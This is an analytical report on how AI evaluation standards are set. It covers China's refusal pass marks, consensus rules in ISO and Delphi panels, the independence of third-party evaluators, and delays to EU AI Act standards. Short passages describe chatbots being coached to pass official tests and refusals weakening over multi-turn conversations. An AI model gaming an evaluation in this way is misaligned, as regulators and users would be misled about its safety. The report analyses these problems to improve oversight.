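A standards body needs to know what counts as a failure before it can set a pass mark. People disagree about what "harmlessness" means, but in China the state defines prohibited content, and many of the 31 risks repeat categories that already apply to online material. A developer may think a question about Taiwan's democratisation is innocent, but that opinion doesn't affect whether the answer passes. Because the state decides what counts as a failure, even someone who considers the test a measure of censorship can still agree on what a 95% refusal rate means.

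The official definitions still leave much open to interpretation. "Harming the national image" is vague, and the first group on the list ends with a catch-all for any other content the law prohibits. Developers also update the questions every month to follow changing censorship instructions, so scores from January and June may reflect different rules.

Officials also cannot decide what a model is able to do. They can decide that an essay on human rights is prohibited, but whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon depends on the model, the person and the obstacles that person would face. The dangers that the drafters dropped in 2024 were mostly ones that depend on a model's abilities.

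Western documents, such as the EU Code of Practice, mostly let developers set the threshold. No Western authority has defined harmful chatbot output as broadly as China has. But a Western standard could similarly set a maximum rate for output that the law already defines as illegal, such as sexual images of children.

### How services score

Chinese regulators list the services that complete the filing process but not those that fall short, and there are no public scores against the standard. Independent evidence is patchy. In *CHiSafetyBench* (2024), which used the same number of risk categories as the standard, two small models from the Chinese company Baichuan refused 72% and 77% of risky questions, but both refused only about 27% when questions followed an earlier conversation.

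Those rates are far below 95%, but the models were old, and Baichuan would have used different questions for a filing. On the questions without a conversation, fewer than 1% of the two models' answers were harmful even though they often failed to refuse, so they could have easily passed the content test despite failing the refusal test badly. With a conversation, the harmful share rose to 14% and 17%, which would also miss the 90% mark. Regulators who test only single questions would not detect this increase.

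More recent results use different scales. In July 2025 CAICT, a state-affiliated research institute, assessed 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT rated one model a controllable risk, three low risk, nine medium risk and two high risk. CAICT also found that one Chinese reasoning model produced harmful output three times as often when testers tried to induce it. Most of CAICT's published results are anonymous, so nobody can compare them with the list of filed services.

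*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that Chinese models' refusals were sensitive to China's domestic politics, but could not establish whether regulation was the cause.

CSET questions how far China can enforce the standard's stricter measures when its AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly. Enforcement seems most doubtful for the rules on training data, such as those on personal information and copyright. Several Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that such requirements are hard to enforce, and a company could hide non-compliant data from regulators. Officials can more easily check whether a chatbot's outputs meet the pass marks, because they can question it themselves. But they may hesitate to hold back many services. *China is worried AI threatens party rule* (Woo, 2025) reports that the authorities fear too much regulation would stifle innovation, citing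 people familiar with the government's thinking.

### The case for fixed marks

With a fixed mark, a company knows before it applies what it has to achieve, and doesn't have to guess what will satisfy an official. A start-up can test its own service, find that it falls below the mark because it refuses only 91% of the relevant questions, and delay its launch until it has fixed the problem.

A pass mark also gives large and small companies the same target, and an official who rejects a company can cite the requirement it missed. It stops developers from moving the threshold after seeing the score, which is tempting for a company that has spent heavily on a model and is about to lose customers to a rival.

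China gets only part of this benefit. If one province accepts 95% and another expects 97%, two equally safe services may be treated differently. Companies that can afford consultants will also know more about what officials really want.

### The case against

Developers may train their models for the test. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve a model and then retesting it, but its test method does not require developers to keep the questions for the final score separate. The International Network's guidance warns against this overlap when evaluators adjust prompts. Telecomlive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies* summarises a Wall Street Journal report on agencies that coach chatbots to pass the official tests.

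Coaching a chatbot to pass a test serves the test's purpose if the chatbot learns to refuse every request of a certain kind. If it learns only the practice questions, officials will not notice unless they keep their own questions secret and replace them often.

A pass can also create false confidence. A service can meet the 90% mark even if one in ten of its responses to risky questions contains prohibited content. The question banks do not have to include long conversations or determined attempts to get round a refusal, although other parts of the standard call for monitoring malicious inputs. The public may reasonably assume an officially approved chatbot is safe, and companies that build on it may assume they don't need to test it further.

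In December 2026 the cybersecurity bureau of China's Ministry of Public Security warned that filing is an entry procedure, not proof of safety, according to Yicai's *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全 需要我们共同维护* (2026). It added that a company offering a public service built on a filed model must still carry out its own security assessment. Publishing each service's score, sample size and number of attempts would also help users see that filing doesn't prove safety, because they could tell a chatbot that passed on its third try with 95.3% from one that scored 99% on its first.

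## Whose agreement counts as consensus

In China the state can decide what counts as a failed answer. Most other bodies that write rules for AI evaluations need people to agree, and they use "consensus" in at least three ways. It can mean that no important interest still objects, that enough people voted in favour, or that a group of governments endorsed the same text. A practice can meet one of these definitions without meeting another, so what ends up in the document depends partly on which definition a body uses and who gets to vote.

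### Three meanings of consensus

SC 42 and JTC 21 use the definition of consensus in ISO/IEC Guide 2, under which even a small minority can stop a proposal if it is an important interest and keeps objecting on a substantial issue. ISO and IEC also hold votes. A draft international standard passes only if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 22 national bodies vote yes and eight vote no, the draft has 73% support but fails because 27% voted against it.

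Each national body has a single vote, so the result can hide much disagreement. If 60% of the experts in each of 30 countries support a draft and 40% oppose it, and each national body follows its majority, the vote is 30 to 0. The discussion before the vote protects the minority, because the committee has to deal with objections then.

Delphi panels define consensus as a threshold share of votes, and the threshold varies by study. *Guidance List for repOrting Bibliometric AnaLyses (GLOBAL)* (2026), which used a Delphi to write a reporting guideline for studies of scientific publishing, required 80% agreement and noted that the literature commonly uses 75%. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi with 272 experts, used a two-part rule for its ratings of who is vulnerable to AI risks and who is responsible for them. At least 90% of the answers had to be within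 one point of the median on a five-point scale, and more than 60% had to equal the median.

These rules measure different things. Suppose 100 experts rate how important a practice is, from 1 to 5. If 25 choose 5, 55 choose 4 and 20 choose 3, then 80% rate it 4 or higher, and the practice would pass a rule that requires 80% high ratings. It would fail the two-part rule, because only 55% chose the median. Now suppose that 20 choose 4, 65 choose 3 and 15 choose 2. This meets the two-part rule, but the experts have agreed that the practice is only moderately important. An 80% figure may therefore show that people support a practice, or only that they gave similar answers.

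Measured consensus also depends on how silent people are counted. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports how often 100 groups of people reached full agreement on a puzzle. The figure was 24% with the dataset's default method, which carries each person's recorded solution forward. It was 52% when the researchers used the answers people actually submitted and 57% when they counted only people who had posted at least one message, although nobody's opinion changed between the counts. A panel on AI evaluations also has to choose how to count a participant who skips a question or drops out after the first round.

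The consensus areas of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science are based on the third meaning, agreement among governments. UK AISI lists them separately from the questions that members left open. Governments agree more easily on general statements than on specific rules. If all ten members had to accept a practice, and each independently had a 95% chance of accepting it, about 60% of practices would pass. Governments influence each other, so the real figure would differ, but one reluctant member can still be enough to leave a specific rule as an open question.

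The table gives invented levels of support for three practices. The four groups of experts are the same size, the threshold is 70% of all experts, and all ten governments must agree.

| Invented practice | Developers | Evaluators | Academics | Officials | All experts | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the result for every question | 20% | 95% | 95% | 90% | 75% | 10 of 10 |
| Have a person read a sample of transcripts | 65% | 60% | 70% | 65% | 65% | 10 of 10 |
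| Test the model without its safeguards before release | 72% | 90% | 80% | 78% | 80% | 8 of 10 |

The first practice passes the threshold and has every government's support, but most developers oppose it. If they keep opposing it, it fails under Guide 2. The second misses the threshold because a third of the experts think it unnecessary, but none of them cares enough to fight it, so it could pass under Guide 2. The third passes the threshold, and its few opponents accept a compromise on wording, but two governments refuse to sign.

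The panel's make-up can also reverse a result. If developers held half the seats instead of a quarter, support for the first practice would fall from 75% to 57%, below the threshold, even though nobody had changed their mind.

### The AI Evaluation Consensus study

In 2026, AI Evaluation Consensus used a two-round Delphi study with 121 participants in four groups to find out which evaluation practices experts could agree on. The project recruits from policy, academia, industry and evaluation practice. The panel accepted 27 of 32 practices and 73 of 109 more detailed sub-items. The project's head of methodology is David Manheim, according to the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Why AI Evaluations Are Broken and How to Fix Them*.

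The systematic review behind *Evaluation Cards*, which has a co-author from AI Evaluation Consensus, supplied material for a Delphi study on evaluation standards that was then under way. *Evaluation Cards* acknowledges that much of the review relied on subjective judgement, although two reviewers worked on each step, and that its focus on highly cited work might under-represent newer or marginal views. A practice that is common in, say, disability advocacy but rare in well-known AI papers may therefore never reach a vote unless a participant or someone in the public consultation proposes it.

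The panel accepted 84% of the practices but only 67% of the sub-items, so a sub-item was about twice as likely to fall short. This is roughly what one would expect if people agree on principles more readily than on how to apply them. Nearly everyone can support "document the settings", for example, while disagreeing about whether those settings should include the maximum answer length. This is awkward for a standard because an auditor needs the details. A committee could adopt the 27 practices and still have to debate a third of the instructions for carrying them out.

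#### Broad and strong consensus

The study set thresholds of 50% for broad consensus and 70% for strong consensus, both below the 75% that *GLOBAL* describes as common. With 121 people voting, strong consensus requires 85 votes in favour and broad consensus requires 61, so up to 60 people could remain unpersuaded. There is no correct percentage, and a low threshold may suit a first attempt to find common ground. But a reader who sees only the word "consensus" will probably imagine something closer to the Guide 2 meaning.

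Despite the labels, a practice can have strong consensus without broad consensus if the 70% threshold applies to the whole panel and the 50% threshold applies to each group. If both thresholds counted the same votes, any practice that met the first would also meet the second. Suppose that three groups have 30 members each and a fourth has 31. In each of the first three, 27 people support a practice, but in the fourth only six do. Overall support is 87 out of 121, or 72%, which clears the threshold for the whole panel, but support in the fourth group is 19%, far below the required half.

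A practice can also have a majority in every group but miss 70% overall, for example if 60% of each group supports it. Anyone who adopts the results in a standard should look at both the total and the figure for each group. Requiring 70% overall and at least 50% in every group is one simple way to ensure that strong consensus includes broad consensus.

In a group of about 30 people, each person also accounts for more than three percentage points, so one absence could move the group's figure from 50% to 47%. Participants could nominate themselves, so even a precise figure would describe the people who took part rather than the wider profession.

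#### The practices that split the groups

The groups disagreed about three kinds of practice: piloting, externally verifiable checks before a run, and data holdouts. Each requires someone to give up time, discretion or openness for a benefit that may go mostly to others, which may explain the disagreement.

Piloting an evaluation means trying it on a small scale first. If 5% of the tasks in an agent test have broken graders, a pilot of 30 random tasks has a 79% chance of including at least one of them. Researchers who build a test to last for years have good reason to want a pilot. An outside evaluator with 20 working days of access to an unreleased model may not, because a four-day pilot would take a fifth of that time. If the model runs on the developer's servers, a pilot also gives the developer an early look at some of the questions.

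An externally verifiable check before a run lets outsiders confirm that the evaluator settled parts of the evaluation in advance. For example, an evaluator could compute a digital fingerprint of its questions and scoring code and give it to a third party. If the evaluator later changed one line of the code, the fingerprint would no longer match. This protects people who rely on the result, such as regulators and buyers. The evaluator must do extra work and can no longer quietly repair a faulty grader halfway through. Because a fingerprint does not reveal the questions, the need for secrecy is a weaker objection to this check than to publishing a full plan.

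A data holdout is a part of the test that the evaluator keeps private, like AILuminate's official prompts. Holdouts raise the question of who can inspect them, and they may not always make scores more useful. Dave and colleagues explored this in a simulation with six AI developers, 51 groups of consumers and 13 benchmarks, in which language models played the organisations and made monthly spending decisions. They compared each benchmark's scores with how satisfied the matching consumers were. Moving from public benchmarks to private holdouts narrowed the gap between scores and satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few.

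The exceptions arose because a holdout can change how much each skill counts toward the score. Suppose users care equally about coding and clear communication, and a model scores 90 on the first and 50 on the second. A public test that weights the two equally gives it 70, which matches its value to users. If the private questions are 80% coding, the model scores 82, which overstates that value by 12 points. Dave and colleagues treat the simulation as a source of hypotheses, since its consumers and weights are invented. Still, it gives participants a reason to reject a rule that requires holdouts everywhere, even if they support holdouts in general.

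#### What the public statement adds

The project launched its guidance after the Delphi and a public consultation, along with a statement that individuals and organisations could sign. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) treats the signatures as a sign of support across sectors. They show that some people in each sector are willing to back the guidance publicly, but not how many object, because people who disagree with the statement simply don't sign it.

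A Delphi study records disagreement, but its design affects whether participants can reconsider their ratings in response. In *GLOBAL*, items that reached the threshold in the first round were final, so participants could not reconsider them after hearing the objections. The AI risk study let participants revise their ratings after they saw the spread of answers and other people's anonymous reasons. One person with a good argument can then persuade the rest, but participants also see where the majority stands, and some may move towards it without being persuaded. A standards committee, by contrast, must try to resolve objections, so a stubborn member with a poor argument can hold up everyone else.

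### Who shapes the text

An article in the *Yale Journal of Law and Technology* argues that AI evaluations carry the authority of standards without the deliberation that justifies it. A score looks like a measurement, and readers may treat it like a crash-test rating, even though a handful of people may have decided what to measure and what counts as a failure.

AILuminate's disclaimer rule, under which wrong medical advice can pass if it carries a disclaimer, shows why it matters who is consulted. The rule has a practical basis, since judging thousands of answers for medical accuracy would be hard. A patients' organisation might still have objected that bad advice harms people even with a disclaimer, but there was no public comment period, so it would have had to join an MLCommons working group to be heard. A buyer who sees a grade of "Good" has no reason to suspect that it depends on such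 a choice.

Formal committees deliberate more, but not everyone can take part on equal terms. EU law requires the European standards organisations to encourage and facilitate participation by small firms, consumer groups and environmental and social interests, but national standards bodies cast the votes. A company with offices in ten countries can have employees on ten national committees, while a charity with two staff may manage to join only one and has to persuade that committee before its view counts.

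Whoever writes the first draft also has influence beyond any formal vote. NIST expects to have no more say than a typical contributor to a national body over the standard developed from its zero draft on AI testing. It also intends the draft to be a high-level framework that doesn't prescribe methods in detail. For example, a civil society group might want the final standard to require separate results for different dialects. If the first draft included that rule, opponents would have to sustain an objection to remove it, but otherwise the group would have to build agreement to add it, and a determined opponent could block the addition. A general first draft is therefore likely to lead to a fairly general standard, even if whoever wrote it has little formal say.

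Public comment, the route that civil rights groups took with NIST AI 800-2, is open to more people but gives them no vote. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil liberties organisation, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly constructed system of outside testing, with rules that neglect such groups, could miss the most consequential causes of risk, overlook the harms that most affect people, and do more to protect AI companies than the public.

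#### The case for listening to developers

Developers can reply that a standard written without them would probably be bad. Evaluations take a lot of time and money and depend on data, logs and access to models. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that the leading AI companies hold most of this information. Even firms that build products on someone else's model rarely have what they need to evaluate it properly in their own setting. A committee of outsiders might require logs that no system produces or specify an attack that stopped working a year ago, mistakes that developers would spot at once.

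This is a good argument for giving developers a voice, but a much weaker one for giving them control, because many of the disputed questions are not about facts that developers know best. An engineer at an AI company can explain how long a test without safeguards would take, but that expertise doesn't settle whether a 1.5% chance of getting bomb-making instructions is tolerable, and the engineer's employer has money at stake in the answer. The companies' knowledge also comes from their control over access, so using it to justify their influence is somewhat circular. Outsiders would need the developers' advice less if they had more access.

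*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes how the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology handle conflicts of interest when writing clinical guidelines. A panel member with a relevant tie to a company, including one that makes a competing product, can join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations that the tie affects. A committee on AI evaluations could likewise let developers comment on every clause but exclude them from votes on pass marks or on access for outsiders.

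That would be hard to reconcile with Guide 2, because developers are an important interest. The protection that keeps companies from overruling a consumer group also lets companies block a rule they dislike. A body that wants the medical rule would have to give up consensus as Guide 2 defines it on the clauses where developers have the most to lose, or issue those clauses as a regulation or a guideline instead.

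### Two documents on outside evaluators

The rules for third-party evaluators depend heavily on who writes them. In 2025, an association of developers and a group of evaluators each published a document on the subject.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) gives its member companies' account of how they use outside assessors. AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, which the AI Evaluator Forum published in December of that year, comes from the assessors' side. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*, and describes AEF-1 as a standard and checklist.

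#### When outsiders get access

In the Frontier Model Forum's account, a developer's internal teams first assess what a model can do and then the measures meant to keep it safe. Outside assessors can support either stage "where appropriate" by confirming the company's results, adding an independent method, or supplying expertise the company lacks. A developer with no specialists in nerve agents, for example, might hire some to write the questions for a chemistry test.

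AEF-1 sets minimum conditions that an evaluation must meet to be called independent, including conditions on access to the model. Suppose a developer offers an evaluator three days with a model whose safeguards cannot be switched off, and the evaluator thinks this is too little to support a claim about dangerous capabilities. The evaluator can cite a list of minimum conditions when asking for more access or declining the work, whereas a description of what companies do where they find it appropriate leaves the decision to the company.

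Neither document can make a developer give evaluators access. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, complains in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* that AI safety claims still rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors that the companies selected. "Entirely" is a slight overstatement, because government institutes also test models. But several of those institutes depend on developers' voluntary cooperation, and an evaluator who needs future access has a reason to please the developer. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with this pressure.

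#### What independence means

The two forums also use "independence" in different senses. The Frontier Model Forum's report mentions *methodological* independence, in which someone else checks a claim in a different way. AEF-1 also covers money and control. One of its conditions is that the developer must not have exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". If a laboratory earns 90% of its income from one developer and designs its own test for that developer's model, its method could be completely independent, but the prospect of losing the client might still affect how it words the conclusion.

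Bak-Coleman found several gaps in AEF-1. For example, its checklist covers whether evaluation staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, but not whether they used to or are about to. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests as relevant if they occurred in the 48 months before an author submitted a paper. In its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, the evaluator METR answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment, although one of its evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR described the talks in the disclosures section of its own report, which is Bak-Coleman's source.

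AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest in general, and a conscientious evaluator would probably take that to include a job offer. But specific questions matter more when the evaluator is less conscientious, and an auditor can check the answers. One question, such as "Has anyone on the team worked for, advised or discussed a job with the developer in the past four years?", would close most of this gap.

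A second gap is that the condition on control mentions only the developer of the system under test, so it would not by itself prevent a competitor from controlling the evaluator. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, became an embedded assessor for OpenAI in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it but does not forbid it. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and an investment alone is not evidence of a biased assessment. A reader would still want to know about the investment before relying on an unfavourable Goodfire report about OpenAI.

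The evaluators' later demands are stricter on this point. In September 2026, after the heads of several leading AI companies had called for outside organisations to work inside their firms, the AI Evaluator Forum's letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) set terms for such work. Under these terms, frontier AI companies should not own or govern the organisations that do this work, or have other significant business with them. This covers rivals as well as the company being assessed, but it is unclear whether a small shareholding counts as ownership. The letter also rules out any payment or reward that depends on the findings. It had more than 100 signatories when it came out and later passed 200.

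Even basic disclosure would improve many published evaluation reports. *Audit Cards* (2025) examined existing reports and found that most omitted important context, such as the auditors' backgrounds and conflicts of interest. It proposed that every report describe who the auditors were, what they covered, their methods and resources, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work.

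#### Who controls the findings

The September letter calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control and to be open about their methods, their findings, the access they had and the broader terms of the work, with help from companies. It also calls for several organisations to work on the main risks and to be free to report disagreements with each other or with the company's staff.

These terms suit some purposes of outside assessment better than others. Suppose a developer hires a laboratory to confirm that a model cannot plan a cyberattack, and the laboratory finds that it can. If the contract lets the developer approve the report, the developer may withhold it from the public or have the problem described as a "limitation". If the laboratory has editorial control, it can report the result. A developer that only wants help with a chemistry test may have a fair reason to keep the details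 private, because they could be dangerous. The evaluators could still disclose that the work took place, who did it and what access they had.

A committee combining the two documents could probably agree that assessors should disclose their financial ties, since disclosure places little burden on an honest developer. It would have more trouble agreeing on the words "where appropriate", because evaluators want conditions that apply even when they inconvenience the developer, while developers want to decide case by case. Under Guide 2, either side could prevent consensus by refusing to give way. A Delphi panel could settle the matter by vote, but the result would depend on how many seats each side had.

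## How long standards take and what is lost by hurrying

Consensus is slow because a committee has to hear objections and try to resolve them. An ISO standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. A European standard takes six years on average, and in October 2026 the European Commission proposed reforms that it expects will cut this to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). Faster routes usually leave out some of the people who would have objected, or produce a document that settles fewer questions.

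### The stages of an international standard

ISO and IEC take a standard through seven stages.

| Stage | Purpose | Usual length |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | National bodies vote on whether to start the project, and offer experts | 12 weeks |
| Preparation | A working group writes the first draft | Varies |
| Committee | Committee members find and settle the main disagreements | 8 to 16 weeks for each round of comments |
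| Enquiry | All national bodies vote, and people outside the committee can comment | 12 weeks |
| Approval | National bodies confirm the final text | 8 weeks |
| Publication | Editors prepare and issue the standard | A few weeks |
| Review | The committee decides whether to keep, revise or withdraw it | At least every five years |

With one short round of committee comments, the votes and comment periods add up to 40 weeks, or about a quarter of the three years. Most of the remaining time goes to drafting and settling comments, so dropping a vote saves less time than it might seem.

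Part 8 of the ISO/IEC 42119 series, on systems that generate text, shows how long the early stages can last. ISO closed the vote on the proposal on 10 June 2025. The project began on 12 September, according to *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8*, a page from DIN, the German standards institute. In June 2026 ISO still listed the project at the start of the preparation stage, although a working group had written a draft. During these early stages, between August and December 2025, OpenAI alone released GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

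A testing standard does not become outdated with each new model, but tests do age. SWE-bench Verified came out in August 2024, and OpenAI stopped recommending it in early 2026. A committee that started writing it into a standard on its release day and took three years would publish the standard in August 2027.

The later stages are slow too. ISO and CEN are jointly revising ISO/IEC 25059, which describes the qualities to look for in an AI system. CEN's Enquiry on the draft closed in March 2026, and CEN plans to publish the standard in July 2027, 16 months later. A long consultation does not ensure that people comment. Lithuania's standards body opened the draft to public comment for eight weeks from 26 December 2025 and recorded no comments, according to its page for CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059*.

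### The stages of a harmonised standard

The process for a harmonised standard adds a request from the Commission at the start and a Commission review at the end. In between, the draft goes through a 12-week Enquiry, in which anyone from a member country can comment, even without belonging to a national standards body (European Trade Union Confederation, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, 2025). After the committee has dealt with the comments, national bodies confirm the result in an eight-week Formal Vote.

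The European Commission says that a standard cited in the Official Journal has an annex matching its clauses to the AI Act's requirements. The annex matters because the presumption of conformity extends only to the requirements the standard covers.

### The late AI Act standards

According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission requested standards for high-risk AI systems in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. JTC 21, the committee writing them, had 23 months for work that takes six years on average. It missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025.

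The committee was also unusually large. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Adam Leon Smith describes hundreds of experts from 35 countries and heated arguments over working methods and who could participate. Smith wrote in an earlier post that the Commission had asked for standards in areas with no established state of the art. A tighter timetable can shorten a draft's wait for a vote, but someone still has to develop the missing methods.

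Late standards are common in Europe. Smith notes that the revision of a cement standard has dragged on for more than a decade. Waiting for a better text also has a cost for manufacturers. When radio equipment had to meet new cybersecurity rules before the standards were ready, Smith writes, nearly all manufacturers had to plan to pay for an outside assessment, because they could not assess their own products without a harmonised standard.

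#### The October 2025 measures

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted measures to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the measures as exceptional and temporary. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish the six most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the drafts for information and final comments. If the Enquiry result was positive, a standard could skip the Formal Vote, and the committee would address any Enquiry comments in the next version.

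*Speed vs Safety* (2025), by the law firm CMS, reports that several committee members objected, warning that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. The affected drafts covered trustworthiness, datasets and bias, on which the committee was already struggling to agree.

Suppose a draft on bias tells companies to compare results by sex and by age, but not for combinations such as older women. A charity points out the gap during the Enquiry. Normally the committee would have to respond before the Formal Vote, and national bodies could reject the text if they found the response inadequate. Under the exceptional measures, the gap could remain until the next version. If the Commission cited the flawed version, a company that followed it would have the presumption of conformity in the meantime.

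CEN and CENELEC can reply that the public Enquiry remains, that work on the next version starts immediately after publication, and that the Commission still reviews the text. The charity might prefer a standard with one gap to no standard. But by the time the second version appears, companies will have built their testing around the first, and some will resist changes that make them repeat the work. CMS advised its clients to expect late changes and early revisions.

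Skipping the Formal Vote saves only about eight weeks. Spending less time on comments saves more, but errors are most likely to be missed at that stage. According to ETUC, the committee's new calendar strictly limited the time for resolving comments. If a draft attracts 600 comments and the committee has 40 hours of meetings, it can spend four minutes on each. Outsiders may also find it hard to tell what happened to their comments. In November 2026 the Ombudswoman asked the Commission to make the process more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

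#### What has come out since

By October 2026 the Commission had cited one standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, which covers the quality management systems of companies that provide high-risk AI. In July, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, listed it as published. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), from Ingenieros.es, reports that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October. That was 41 months after the original request. EN 18286 was already about to enter its Enquiry when CEN and CENELEC adopted the exceptional measures, so it provides little evidence of whether the small drafting group saved time.

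The other standards were still in development in October, although the target quarter had begun. They include the drafts on bias, datasets, cybersecurity and the accuracy of computer vision, which are more directly relevant to evaluations. A company that sells software for screening job applicants can now use a cited standard to show that its management system meets the Act, but it has no such standard for its tests of accuracy or bias.

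The rules for general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026), but by October the Commission had not requested standards for these models. If it made a request in January 2027 and the work took as long as it did for EN 18286, the first standard would gain legal effect in June 2030.

### How late standards changed the law

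The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed making their start date depend on the availability of standards. Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, reports in *New application dates high risk AI system rules* that a transition period would begin once the standards or a substitute were ready, and that the rules would apply no later than 2 December 2027.

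The Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, attributes the delay partly to late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline.

| Type of high-risk system | Old date | New date |
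|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The new date for hiring software is the final date the Commission had proposed. Under the Commission's plan, however, the rules could have applied earlier if the standards had been ready. Fixed dates removed that possibility but made the timing certain.

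The fixed dates also improved the incentives in the committee. If the law could not start until a standard was ready, a company could postpone the law by raising objections to the draft, at least until the final date. With a fixed date, the same company has a reason to help finish the standard, because it will have to comply with or without one.

The timetable is still tight. *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*, from CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, reported that several standards were expected only by April 2027. At least three months passed between the publication of EN 18286 and its citation. If the April standards also took three months to be cited, the seller of hiring software would have about five months to adapt its testing before the rules applied.

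The Commission has two substitutes if the standards are late again. It can adopt common specifications, technical requirements that it writes itself and that can also create a presumption of conformity. These keep the legal effect of standards but lack the committee's consensus. It can also issue guidelines, which CADE reports the Commission was preparing. Because guidelines are not binding, they are quicker and less controversial, but they give a company less protection if an authority challenges its testing.

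### Technical specifications and codes of practice

A technical specification skips two stages of the ISO process, the Enquiry and the final approval vote. Only the committee's own members vote on the text, and ISO reviews it after three years instead of five. Skipping the two stages can make the last steps much faster. ISO (2025) released the final draft of Part 2 of the 42119 series on 26 May 2025 and had moved it to publication by 5 August, ten weeks later. The revision of ISO/IEC 25059, a full standard, needs 16 months from the end of its Enquiry.

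The faster route means less scrutiny from outside the committee. A hospital association that would first hear of a draft when its national body announced an Enquiry would miss the chance to comment. The route also does little to speed up projects that stall early. ISO plans to publish Part 8 as a technical specification too, but it was still in preparation a year after the vote to start it.

Codes of practice bypass the standards bodies. The Commission chose independent experts to write the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and they took about ten months, from autumn 2024 to July 2025. They consulted widely, but no national body or company could block the text. Developers therefore had guidance on evaluations years before a harmonised standard could have been ready.

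A company that follows the code does not get the presumption of conformity, and parts of the text needed explanation after it was published. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets a single commitment, on who within a company is responsible for managing serious risks. It analyses the ordinary meaning, context and purpose of the text, much as a court would analyse a statute, and gives practical recommendations, including a detailed checklist. Some of this work might have been unnecessary if the people who had to apply the code had spent another year debating its wording. But developers would have had no code to follow during that year, and consensus standards also contain vague clauses, sometimes because the parties could not agree on anything more precise.

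### A taskforce that revises its own rules

A code can become outdated as easily as a standard. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) proposed a permanent EU body of independent researchers to keep the rules for evaluating general-purpose models up to date. The body would publish revised standards about every twelve months, or sooner if someone raised a justified alert. It would also approve outside evaluators, check the methods and results of evaluations, and identify cases where a standard would not improve safety.

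Paskov and colleagues suggested that either of two bodies provided for in the AI Act could host the taskforce. Members of the Scientific Panel must be independent of AI developers, which would protect the taskforce from their influence but deprive it of some expertise. The Advisory Forum admits industry members and gives CEN a permanent seat, which would make it easier to connect the taskforce's rules with formal standards. Both bodies now exist. The Forum held its second meeting on 16 November 2026, when it adopted its rules of procedure and elected one co-chair for commercial interests and one for non-commercial interests, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The AI Act had entered into force more than two years earlier, so even setting up a body that could host such a taskforce took most of the time that ISO needs to develop a standard.

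The taskforce could also become slow. Paskov and colleagues list possible causes, including bureaucracy, transparency and conflict-of-interest requirements, and the need for consensus. They suggest letting the taskforce design its own procedures. That would help it move faster, but some of the procedures that slow a committee down also require it to answer objections from a consumer group or a small company. A taskforce without those procedures would need another way to show that it had listened, such as publishing its reasons for rejecting each major objection.

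Yearly revision also makes results harder to compare. If one developer tests a model in December under the old rules and a rival tests in January under the new ones, a buyer may not know whether a five-point gap comes from the models or the rules. The taskforce could reduce this problem by retesting a few older models under each new version. Evaluators would also have to keep learning new procedures, and Paskov and colleagues warn that too much extra work could discourage people from entering a field that is short of talent. They also warn that having standards could make people think the risks are under control.

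### Zero drafts and NIST's outline

NIST has tried to save time by preparing "zero drafts", which it writes with public input and makes as complete as it can before a standards committee starts work. It plans to submit its zero draft on AI testing to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in SC 42. If INCITS/AI proposes the draft and SC 42 accepts it, the draft will go through the usual consensus process and NIST will stop maintaining it.

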